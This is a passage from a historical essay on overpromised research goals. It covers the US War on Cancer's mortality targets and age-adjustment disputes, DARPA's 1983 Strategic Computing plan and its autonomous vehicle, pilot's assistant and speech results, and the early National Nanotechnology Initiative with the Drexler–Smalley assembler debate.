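The unadjusted rate rises by two-thirds, almost entirely because the country has aged. With Year 2's age mix as the standard, the Year 1 rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 240, and the increase nearly disappears. With Year 1's mix, the rate falls slightly. Neither standard is wrong. The death rate dropped by a fifth among the young and rose by a twentieth among the old, so whether the adjusted rate rises or falls depends on how much weight the standard gives the old.

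In the United States, similarly, cancer death rates fell between 1950 and 1980 in every age group under 50 and rose substantially in the older groups. A correspondent showed this in one of the letters about the article that the journal printed in October 1986. Bailar and Smith had used the 1980 population as their standard for age adjustment. They knew that deaths had fallen among people under 30, but that group accounted for only 1 or 2% of cancer deaths.

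Other letters repeated the defence Rauscher had used against Greenberg. Patients who died in 1982 had often fallen ill in the early 1970s, so their deaths provided little evidence about newer treatments. This objection was fair in 1986 but would weaken every year. Ezra Greenspan, an oncologist in New York, added that many doctors were still not using the drug combinations that worked best against breast cancer.

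The sharpest disagreement was over lung cancer. Excluding it turned the 8% rise in age-adjusted cancer mortality since 1950 into a 13% fall. Rauscher had made much the same point in 1975, when he said that cancer deaths among men were falling if one left out cancers linked to smoking. Bailar and Smith thought it was too convenient to exclude lung cancer, since research had failed to find a good treatment for it. If one also left out cancers of the stomach and cervix, which had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment, the rate had hardly changed, from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980.

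Which side was right depends on the claim one is testing. To judge whether doctors had got better at treating breast or colon cancer, one should leave out lung cancer. But Congress had promised to conquer cancer, and a patient with lung cancer would reasonably have expected to be included, so the right test of that promise is age-adjusted mortality from all cancers. The institute had chosen this measure for its next big goal, though it still used survival rates to describe its past progress.

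Eleven years later, Bailar and Heather Gornik reported in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997) that age-adjusted mortality in 1994 was 200.9 per 100,000, 6% higher than in 1970. It had started to fall, by 1% since 1991, and they credited much of the decline to less smoking and better screening. This time The Cancer Letter described the differences between their data and the institute's as mostly technical, and nobody disputed the mortality figures. Time reported the same turning point as a fall from 135 to 130. Its figures are lower than Bailar and Gornik's, almost certainly because they use a younger standard population.

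The 1997 article did get the attention of Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the subcommittee that funded NIH. At a hearing in Los Angeles, he waved a copy of *USA Today* with a headline asking whether the "Billion-Dollar War On Cancer" was a bust, and he began planning a hearing on the question. Yet Specter went on to help lead a successful campaign to double NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and the cancer institute's share of that money raised its budget to $4.59 billion.

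### New dates

By then the institute had already set another target, announced in the mid-1980s, of halving age-adjusted cancer mortality by 2000. Bailar and Smith said at the time that this would take a "precipitous and unprecedented decline" in a rate that was still rising. The institute's prevention division began to reassess the goals in May 1992, according to a headline in the Cancer History Project's archive. In 2000 the death rate was less than 10% below its 1991 peak.

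In 2003 the director of the National Cancer Institute, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a bolder goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He said he expected cancer to persist as a manageable disease that patients would live with. Even so, the goal was clearly an overpromise, because the death rate was falling by only about 1% a year and nothing in that trend suggested that it would reach zero in twelve years. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

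Setting the goal does not seem to have hurt von Eschenbach's career, since he went on to run the Food and Drug Administration. The institute's budget stopped growing soon afterward. The National Cancer Institute's *Budget Snapshot* projected a nearly flat budget from 2004 to 2009, which meant a 21% loss of purchasing power. But funding stagnated across NIH once the doubling ended, and the deadline was still years away, so a broken promise cannot have been the cause.

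In January 2016, days after the 2015 deadline passed, President Barack Obama called for America to become the country that "cures cancer once and for all". He put Vice President Joe Biden, whose son had died of brain cancer the year before, in charge of a Cancer Moonshot. Its official aim was to make ten years of progress in five. Failure would be hard to show, because nobody can say how much progress ten years would otherwise have brought. In December Congress authorised $1.8 billion for the moonshot over seven years, as part of a larger medical research bill that passed the Senate by 94 votes to 5.

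As president, Biden relaunched the Moonshot in February 2022 with a measurable goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. The institute had once aimed to do the same in about 15 years. Halving the rate in 25 years requires an average fall of 2.7% a year, roughly double the pace since 1991, which is ambitious but not absurd.

The Moonshot's dedicated money ran out after fiscal 2023, and Congress did not renew it. Congress had just agreed to cap domestic spending as part of a deal over the federal debt, so the lapse does not necessarily show that legislators had lost patience. The squeeze on the National Cancer Institute's budget also began long before the new goal. The institute estimated that its budget could buy 13% less research in 2023 than in 2003.

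The missed dates don't appear to have made it harder to win support for the next promise, most likely because voters never stopped wanting a cure and few politicians want to vote against one. It probably also helped that the people who set a target had usually left office by the time it fell due. From the 1990s onwards, supporters could also point to a falling death rate, though it was falling far more slowly than they had promised.

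### Where the progress came from

Age-adjusted cancer mortality fell 34% from its peak in 1991 to 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026*. The society estimates that about 4.8 million fewer Americans died of cancer than would have if the rate had stayed at its peak. Five-year survival, relative to the general population, has reached 70%. Some of the gain in survival reflects earlier diagnosis, for the reasons Bailar and Smith gave, but that objection does not apply to the fall in mortality.

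Treatment deserves part of the credit, though less than the campaigners of 1971 would have expected. Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute and colleagues (2024) estimated that the country avoided 5.9 million deaths from five major cancers between 1975 and 2020, and attributed about four-fifths of them to prevention and screening. Reduced smoking alone accounted for more than half of the total, preventing about 3.4 million deaths from lung cancer.

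The National Cancer Advisory Board, which oversaw the programme, had seen the importance of smoking early on. In November 1973 it passed a resolution on cigarettes and lung cancer and sent it to the White House, asking for publicity. The Cancer Letter reported that by the following March the White House had either lost the resolution or overlooked it.

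## Strategic Computing and the promise of thinking machines

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a schedule for building intelligent machines. It specifies speeds, vocabulary sizes and fiscal years, so its promises are much easier to compare with the results than those of the 1971 cancer campaigners, who gave Congress a goal and a date but no schedule for getting there.

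### The plan of October 1983

DARPA wanted computers that could plan and reason in a "human-like" way, see their surroundings, and understand speech and written English. It estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years. The budget was $50 million for fiscal 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and funding for the next two years would depend on progress.

Much of the optimism came from expert systems, programs that imitate specialists by applying rules that programmers have collected from them. A rule from a mechanic might be "if the engine is hot and the oil pressure is low, check the pump". A typical system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA aimed for a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second.

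To show what the technology was for, DARPA chose one application for each of three armed services:

- For the Army, a vehicle that would drive itself up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, find a target and report what it saw.
- For the Air Force, a pilot's assistant that would watch over the aircraft, warn of failures, advise on tactics and take spoken orders in a noisy cockpit.
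- For the Navy, a battle management system that would work out what an enemy fleet intended, propose responses, simulate their results and write up the plan the commander chose.

All three depended on progress in vision, speech or language, and DARPA set dated goals for each.

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Written language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Understand some commands and database queries |
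| 1988 | Match landmarks with a map | 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Understand paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats |
| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | (1989) 200 words from any speaker, in severe noise | Hold a conversation about a plan |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 10,000 words from any speaker, in moderate noise | (1993) Understand streams of text and explain its conclusions |

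Some of the numbers behind these goals were less certain than they looked. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but later in the same chapter gave the figure as a trillion operations. DARPA extrapolated both figures from a very low base. The plan describes a university's experimental cart that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same calculations would have had to run 15,000 times faster, and a battlefield is harder to interpret than a corridor.

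DARPA described the schedule as open to revision and admitted that difficult challenges lay ahead, but it also said it believed the goals were achievable. The goals were therefore forecasts as well as targets, like President Johnson's "realistic" health goals.

### Kahn, Cooper and the need for a product

The schedule came out of a long argument inside DARPA. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

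Robert Kahn conceived the programme. He ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the basic protocols of the internet. He thought that better chips, computers with many processors and AI were ready to advance, and that progress in each would help the others. He wanted to pay for research across the whole field, mostly to strengthen what he called the technology base. He expected useful products to follow, but did not want to say which ones or when. Kahn liked to compare research with the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described the American West before they explored it.

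Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981, after running a NASA space centre and working in the satellite business. He sounded out members of Congress and their aides, and concluded that nobody would get hundreds of millions of dollars without a clear benefit. The term "technology base" meant little to people outside computing. Cooper wanted weapons that a general could picture, each with a target date and milestones.

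Kahn's colleagues complained that Cooper was using the methods of the Apollo programme to pursue machine intelligence. Apollo's engineers had applied known science to a fixed goal, but nobody knew how to make a computer tell a bush from a boulder, so nobody could say how long it would take. Medical scientists had raised the same objection in 1971 to a comparison with the moon landing. Cooper's answer was essentially political. He said that Congress had a large deficit and other uses for the money.

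Kahn compromised gradually. His draft of May 1983 proposed $689 million for a first phase, of which only $130.5 million would go to applications. This did not satisfy Cooper. When Kahn went into hospital for surgery in September, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly recruited from Xerox, to produce a version he could sell. Kahn had reasoned that research would make new applications possible. Conway's team reversed this, so that applications would "pull" the research along.

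Kahn thought the new draft was "inflammatory", but under pressure from Cooper he supplied the timelines. To produce them, he asked specialists around the country where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. He then insisted that the plan carry no author's name. Experts in the field wrote much of DARPA's schedule, so computer scientists bear more responsibility for its dates than cancer researchers did for 1976, which lobbyists and legislators picked.

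Cooper's version sold easily. He also exploited fear of Japan. In October 1981 its government had announced a ten-year programme to build "Fifth Generation" computers with human-like intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". A senior congressional aide urged Cooper to ask for more money. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and privately thought its researchers were far behind. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. His warning about Japan is therefore harder to excuse than Sidney Farber's claim about a cancer cure, which Farber seems to have believed.

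President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983, about six weeks after DARPA finished the plan. DARPA's annual support for AI rose from $14 million to $44 million.

Roland and Shiman argue that researchers saw the programme as money for basic work, while Congress and the armed services expected robots and electronic co-pilots. By Kahn's standard, the programme would succeed if it strengthened American computing. But Congress had voted for Cooper's version, which promised military applications, so it is fair to judge the programme by whether it delivered the autonomous vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the fleet battle-management system.

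Cooper's approach also meant that contractors had to begin designing machines around components that did not exist, because politically he could not wait several years for the research before starting on the applications.

### Who objected at the time

The best-known critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in 1981. Its members worried most about nuclear war. They called the planned vehicles "killer robots" and asked who would write the rules for opening fire and whether a machine would notice women and children in its path.

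They also doubted that the technology would work. One of them, Severo Ornstein, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype". This doubt was compatible with their fear of killer robots, because a commander who trusts an unreliable machine with a weapon may be more dangerous than one who has no such machine. Their opposition did DARPA little harm, and according to Roland and Shiman, it improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon.

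In December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, a Defense Science Board panel endorsed the programme, but two senior engineers on the panel dissented. Frederick Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett was president of Mitre, a company that had grown out of work on air defence. Brooks complained that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He would have backed powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. This was good advice, since commercial spending on personal computers soon far exceeded all spending on Strategic Computing.

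The vehicle worried even the people responsible for its vision. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge of the applications, helped poll experienced vision researchers on what the vehicle could achieve and by when. He found their answers too conservative and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, considered the project "a real stretch". Both recollections appear in the Good Science Project's detailed and generally sympathetic account of the three applications.

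Most commentators in the computer press treated the exaggeration as DARPA's problem and did not worry that a failure might hurt the whole field, but some AI researchers did. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the autonomous vehicles did not roll, start-up companies failed, and a backlash made it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall after high expectations.

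Specialists who had the same evidence as DARPA openly doubted the vehicle, which is a good sign that the agency had overpromised. There was much less reason to call the speech goals an overpromise.

### The vehicle and computer vision

DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. In May 1985 the vehicle followed an empty road for about 1,000 metres at about 3.6 km/h, slower than most people walk. For about 15% of the distance it relied on a stored guess about where the road went, because its vision software could not keep up.

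The vehicle then improved quickly. In November 1985 it passed a test with a target speed of 10 km/h on a course with a sharp bend. By 1986 the demonstrations required speeds of around 20 km/h on a 10 km track with some obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it made its first extended drive across open country, steering around gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it had planned itself. This was an achievement, though still far short of a 50 km reconnaissance mission at up to 60 km/h.

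The demonstrations made the vehicle look more capable than it was. Small changes in light or shadow could make it behave differently from one day to the next. The obstacle-avoidance software for one demonstration worked on the chosen road but failed in a car park. Martin Marietta spent up to six months preparing for each demonstration, which left little time to test new ideas from the universities. When a review panel met after the November 1987 demonstration to discuss the next phase, Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told it that the project was "too much demo-driven".

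DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted it. Running it would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and the Army had never asked for a robot scout. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

Carnegie Mellon did better with a less public project. Ohlander had paid it to build its own research vehicles, called NavLab, and the first two cost a total of $1.2 million. The team had no yearly speed targets, so it could use slow methods that looked promising and wait for faster computers. In 1988 a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, described a program called ALVINN that steered with a neural network, a system that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He had trained it on about 1,200 simulated pictures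 of roads. By 1995 a successor had steered a vehicle for 98% of a journey across the United States, while people worked the accelerator and brake.

The comparison gives some support to both sides of the argument inside DARPA. Carnegie Mellon had a concrete goal, as Cooper would have wanted, and testing on a real vehicle exposed weaknesses that laboratory work would have missed. The public deadlines seem to have been the problem, since they rewarded Martin Marietta for passing the next test by any means available.

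### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's planners

The Air Force was much keener on its application than the Army was. Starting in 1986, Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft led two teams and paid half the development costs because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter. The design combined five expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics and communication with the pilot.

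In March 1988 Lockheed's version flew a simulated mission. It diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan when the situation changed and advised the pilot on evasive action. But the computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. The engineers reasonably expected faster computers to solve this.

Other difficulties had less to do with speed. Each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot could get conflicting advice. Lockheed partly fixed this by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do, but the software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. By about 1991 it was clear that the assistant would not reach the cockpit. Two of the Air Force officers responsible, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that year that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". This was a direct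 result of starting the applications and the research at the same time.

Battle management went better, largely because the Navy wanted it and helped to build it. In 1985 contractors installed computers near the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed them the same data the commanders used. Naval officers tried out each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could cut the time for some planning jobs from 15 hours to 90 minutes. The Navy also took a related system to sea in 1986, although it could not yet work in real time.

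The naval software was useful, and the Good Science Project considers the work a clear success. It is less clear that the Navy got what the 1983 plan had described. DARPA had promised a system that would infer an enemy's intentions, explain its reasoning and revise its own rules after each engagement. A tool that monitors ships and speeds up planning is much more modest.

### Expert systems, speech and language

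DARPA also hoped for a general-purpose expert system, a shell that any of the three applications could fill with its own rules. In 1984 it awarded contracts of about $1.8 million and $1.3 million to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young Californian companies that Feigenbaum had helped to start. IntelliCorp's shell was supposed to plan, explain its conclusions, keep track of several hypothetical situations and learn from the knowledge it already held. Researchers had tackled each of these problems separately, but never together in one program.

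Neither company produced the universal tool. Faster computers could apply more rules per second, but someone still had to write the rules, and experts rely on a vast amount of common sense that they never think to mention. *Computer technology*, John Alic's review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites this need for common-sense knowledge as one of the main technical uncertainties of the time.

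Speech recognition was the programme's best result. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy, which put it ahead of the goal for 1988. The Good Science Project reports that DARPA never had to lower its target of 10,000 words, though this doesn't show that anyone met the target in full, with any speaker, natural grammar and moderate noise. By 1993 DARPA's evaluations used vocabularies of up to 20,000 words, with people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, so the forecast was at least close.

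This success came from statistical methods that estimate which words most probably produced a given sound. A few groups had kept working on these methods after DARPA managers cut speech research heavily in the mid-1970s. The methods were ready to benefit from faster chips in a way that expert systems were not.

The language work started well too. By 1986 the research company BBN had a system called IRUS that had a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words and let naval staff query a database in their own jargon. This met the first goal in DARPA's table. The Good Science Project says the language work as a whole met its goals, but these were mostly too vague to miss. A more specific goal was software that could pick out the key events in a text and retrieve them with at least 95% accuracy. In the competitions that DARPA sponsored in the early 1990s, the best programs found little more than half of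 the information they were meant to find in news reports.

### Did DART repay the investment?

Supporters of the AI programme often point to DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, a program for scheduling the movement of troops and equipment. The US military used it when moving an army to Saudi Arabia during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their widely used AI textbook that DART produced in hours plans that would have taken weeks by older methods. They also report DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI.

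The claim that DART's savings repaid DARPA's spending on AI is plausible but poorly supported. DARPA was spending $44 million a year on AI in the mid-1980s. A decade at that rate would have cost $440 million, so DART would have had to save at least several hundred million dollars. Moving an army overseas is expensive enough that better scheduling could save that much. But checking the claim requires an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, which is usually not given. The claim also comes from DARPA, whose spending it defends.

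Logistics was not one of the three applications in the 1983 plan, although the Defense Science Board panel suggested it the following year. DART, a logistics planning tool, is good evidence that military AI research produced something valuable, but it does not show that the original forecasts were sound.

### Why the money for AI fell

The first budget squeeze came from the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, not from broken promises. The law, which also held down cancer research budgets, took effect in March 1986 and cut the defence accounts it covered by 4.9%. The Reagan administration protected its missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other military research had to absorb more of the reduction. At that point the vehicle had passed both of its tests, the pilot's assistant had barely begun, and DARPA had not yet missed any important goal.

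Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He cut AI funding sharply and favoured other kinds of computing. He had already written a sceptical essay on the limits of AI, and he regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming. He thought DARPA should save its energy for the next big wave, as a surfer does, and he did not believe that AI was it.

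This is better evidence of lost credibility than anything in the history of the War on Cancer. Schwartz controlled the money, and he said he cut it because the technology had disappointed. But a funder may drop research that isn't working whether or not anyone has exaggerated its prospects. To blame the promises, one would have to show that Schwartz would have been more patient with the same results if DARPA had predicted less. He was already sceptical before he took the job, which suggests that he wouldn't have been. The promises probably still did some harm, because they steered money into showpieces and made the failures easy to see.

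Cooper, Kahn and Conway, who had made the promises, all left DARPA in 1985, well before most of the goals were due.

The programme's total budget shows little sign of a penalty, but AI's share of it shrank. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at about $1 billion. If DARPA had reached the planned $150 million a year in 1986 and stayed there until 1993, the total would have been $1.345 billion. But DARPA had always expected spending to decline after about 1990, so $1 billion may not be a shortfall.

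That share shrank further when DARPA changed the goal. From about 1990 it folded the programme into a government-wide effort called High Performance Computing and Communications, and dropped machine intelligence in favour of "grand challenges", large scientific calculations that needed very fast computers. Some of Strategic Computing's better results, such as computers with thousands of processors, fitted the new goal, and under the new name DARPA could avoid an awkward account of what the old programme had achieved. Congress passed a law supporting the effort in 1991, which it would hardly have done if legislators had lost faith in DARPA's computing managers.

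Later judgements of the programme vary with the standard applied. The computer scientist Jonathan Bowen, in Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), wrote that most people deemed it a failure. Alic thought that label misleading because the goals kept changing and there were few good measures of success. Bowen is closer to the truth if the programme is measured against what Cooper told Congress. In the mid-1990s a DARPA office director withdrew support from Roland and Shiman's history, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

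The AI winter of the late 1980s extended beyond DARPA, and much of it had commercial causes. The market for expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main programming language of AI, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for less. Many businesses also found their expert systems costly to keep up to date. These customers had been listening to AI companies, not to DARPA's testimony in Congress. But they were all buying "AI", so disappointment with one product could easily spread to the rest. McDermott's forecast was roughly right about the companies but too gloomy about government money, since DARPA kept funding speech, language and vision research throughout.

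### The 1983 goals today

Machines have now met or passed many of the goals in DARPA's plan. In 2005 a Stanford vehicle won a DARPA race by driving itself 212 km through the Mojave Desert at an average of about 31 km/h, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through city traffic. Phones transcribe speech from unfamiliar speakers, with vocabularies far larger than 10,000 words. Language models can hold a conversation about a plan, summarise a stream of reports and explain their conclusions, though the explanations are not always reliable. DARPA had expected to reach those last goals by 1990 and 1993, about thirty years too early.

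The sceptics of the 1980s were therefore right to doubt the dates, but anyone who concluded that the goals were impossible was wrong. Schwartz was right that AI was not the next wave, but when it came it was bigger than he seems to have expected.

Today's systems also use different methods, learning from enormous numbers of examples, as ALVINN did from its 1,200 pictures of roads, rather than relying on knowledge that people write down as rules. In 1983 DARPA called expert systems perhaps the most "stunning" advance in the field and mentioned machine learning only briefly, among the abilities it hoped to develop later. Kahn had warned that nobody could know in advance which path would lead to machine intelligence. ALVINN came out of a university project that DARPA had added to the programme partly because its showcase vehicle was too busy preparing for demonstrations.

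## The National Nanotechnology Initiative and molecular machines

Nanotechnology is engineering at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of ten hydrogen atoms in a row. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) funds research at this scale. Its advocates were more careful with dates than DARPA had been in 1983, and placed many of their goals twenty years away. But nanotechnology owed much of its fame to a molecular machine that the NNI never set out to build, and which one of the programme's leading supporters was calling impossible by 2001.

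### Drexler's assemblers

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might one day arrange atoms one by one. He imagined using machine tools to make smaller tools, which would make smaller ones still. Eric Drexler, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a different plan in 1981. As Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) explains, he started from biology. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by linking smaller molecules in a set order. Some proteins already work like motors, pumps or cables. Drexler's plan had roughly four steps:

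1. Chemists learn to design new proteins that fold into useful parts.
2. They combine the parts into machines that can hold reactive molecules in exact positions.
3. Those machines build a second generation from tougher materials, which can work without water.
4. The second generation builds large objects, including more machines like itself.

Drexler called the machines assemblers. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined one that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, a single machine would become more than 68 billion. If the copies were then used to make something useful, manufacturing would cost almost nothing. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, lists some of the other benefits Drexler predicted, including production without pollution, colonies in space and something close to immortality. Drexler also recognized that such a machine might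 not stop copying itself, and wrote in the same book that replicating assemblers "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

In June 1992 Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who was about to become Bill Clinton's running mate. Creative Loafing, an American weekly, quotes Gore as saying he couldn't remember a more interesting panel. Many scientists were much less impressed. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of how advocates won the NNI, quotes one critic who called the movement "nanoreligion", but credits Drexler and his allies with bringing nanotechnology to the attention of policymakers.

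### Selling the initiative

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, did much to turn this interest into a programme. He wanted to rid the field of exaggerated claims, and the first report he organised was sober. McCray found that the grander visions returned as the campaign for money intensified. In April 1998 Neal Lane, who became Clinton's science adviser that year, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler.

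Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms, made the most memorable promise in testimony to the House on 22 June 1999. Chemotherapy for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma was making his hair fall out, and he called the treatment a "blunt tool". He predicted that in twenty years nanotechnology would have produced "cancer-seeking missiles" that killed only the cancer cells, a passage one of his former students later read to the Senate Commerce Committee. Smalley said he might not live to see it. In the longer extract published by ABC-CLIO, he also predicted that cancer, or at least his own type, would be a thing of the past.

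He was more cautious about commercial prospects. According to the American Institute of Physics report *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), he said products might be 10 or 20 years away and a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company yet. Ralph Merkle, a Xerox computer scientist who worked on Drexler's ideas, testified alongside him and listed self-replicating systems among the subjects that needed research. Drexler's vision was therefore still part of the case for the programme in 1999.

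Clinton announced the NNI at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, Clinton (2000) asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find tumours of only a few cells. Lane and Kalil (2005), who had been the programme's main advocates in the White House, write in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that they developed such examples with researchers, looking for challenges that were "ambitious but plausible" and easy to explain to the public.

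Clinton said that some of these goals would take 20 years or more, and that government should pay for the work because companies would not wait that long. The time frame was honest, though, like the deadlines for the cancer targets, it would end after the people who set it had left office. Clinton was less guarded a year later, in an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *Clinton on nanotech*. He raised the prospect of a "100 percent cure and prevention rate" for every kind of cancer, though he said this was "in the imagination".

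Federal agencies were spending $270 million a year on nanotechnology, and Clinton asked for $495 million. (The White House fact sheet issued that day, *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), gives $497 million with a correction.) His officials also warned about competition from Japan and Europe, and pointed out that physics and chemistry had fallen behind medicine in the budget. Another selling point was a forecast, promoted by Roco, that the world market for nanotechnology products would reach $1 trillion by 2015 and employ two million workers. Congress provided $422 million according to Lane and Kalil, or $465 million according to McCray.

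Most of these statements were hopes for a distant date, and calling them overpromises would be harsh. Smalley's testimony, however, was a forecast. Its claim about targeted drugs had some support, since US regulators had approved rituximab, an antibody that attaches to lymphoma cells, in 1997. He had much less evidence that the disease would disappear.

### The vision becomes a liability

In April 2000, while Congress was considering Clinton's request, *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy took Drexler's assemblers seriously but, unlike Drexler, wanted researchers to stop working on them. If machines could copy themselves, he argued, someone might release them by accident or on purpose, and they could destroy the living world. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

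The essay doesn't seem to have cost the NNI any money. McCray found no direct evidence that it influenced Congress that summer, and Lane and Kalil remember very little opposition. But the programme's supporters were nervous because they had watched the public turn against genetically modified food. In November 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a murderous swarm of tiny robots. The following April the House held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. The background paper in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) discusses Joy and Crichton, but adds that many experts regarded Joy's scenario as science fiction. eWeek's *Growing Smaller* reports that a Canadian campaign group was demanding a halt to the commercial production of nanomaterials.

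Smalley responded by denying that the dangerous machine could exist. In a government report on the social implications of nanotechnology, he called tiny self-copying robots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. He also wrote that this "nightmare dream" should not scare the country away from the NNI. Because his argument would have protected the funding if it was right, the technical case needs to be checked on its own merits.

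### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and enzymes

Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that a molecular assembler couldn't work. He pictured it as a robot with fingers that picks up single atoms and puts them in place. Because a chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it, the robot would have to control perhaps a dozen atoms at once, in a space about a nanometre wide. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that some atoms would bond to a finger and couldn't be released.

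Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters and an introduction by Baum. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the spot where it would react. The molecule's atoms would already be bonded together, so the assembler would not need to hold each one. Enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells) and ribosomes already control reactions without fingers.

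In his reply Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and living things can't make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that industry uses. He concluded that an assembler with enzymes could make only the kinds of materials that living things make, and that one without water would need chemistry that nobody had discovered.

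Drexler replied that he was describing a factory, with no enzymes or living cells. Computers would control tiny conveyors and arms that would bring molecules together in a chosen position. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and many collisions produce something the chemist didn't want. Holding the molecules in position would prevent most of these side reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose a different reaction. Drexler's calculations suggested that each device could perform about a million steps a second with very few errors.

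Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, he wrote, but seldom the one you want, because the atoms have to move along a particular path and a simple arm can't guide them all. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "a very, very short list". Better control would require a tool much like an enzyme, which led him back to his earlier point about water. He then told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," after describing essays he had read by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom were frightened of self-copying robots.

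Smalley was partly wrong about water. *Is the Revolution Real?*, a reply from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, cites research from 1984 showing that many enzymes can work in other liquids, and notes that some act on vapours with no liquid at all. This refutes Smalley's claim that enzyme-like tools must be wet, but it doesn't show that such tools could build a computer or that anyone could make a factory out of them.

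The exchange settled only that a machine with a finger for every atom would fail, which Drexler had never disputed. He and Smalley still disagreed about how many useful reactions a machine can carry out reliably by positioning molecules. Only experiments could answer that, and hardly anyone had done them. Smalley had good reasons to think assemblers would be extremely difficult to build, but he had not shown that they were impossible. Drexler's claim that his detailed calculations had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny" was weaker than it sounds, because most experimental chemists had ignored them.

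### The study that Congress dropped

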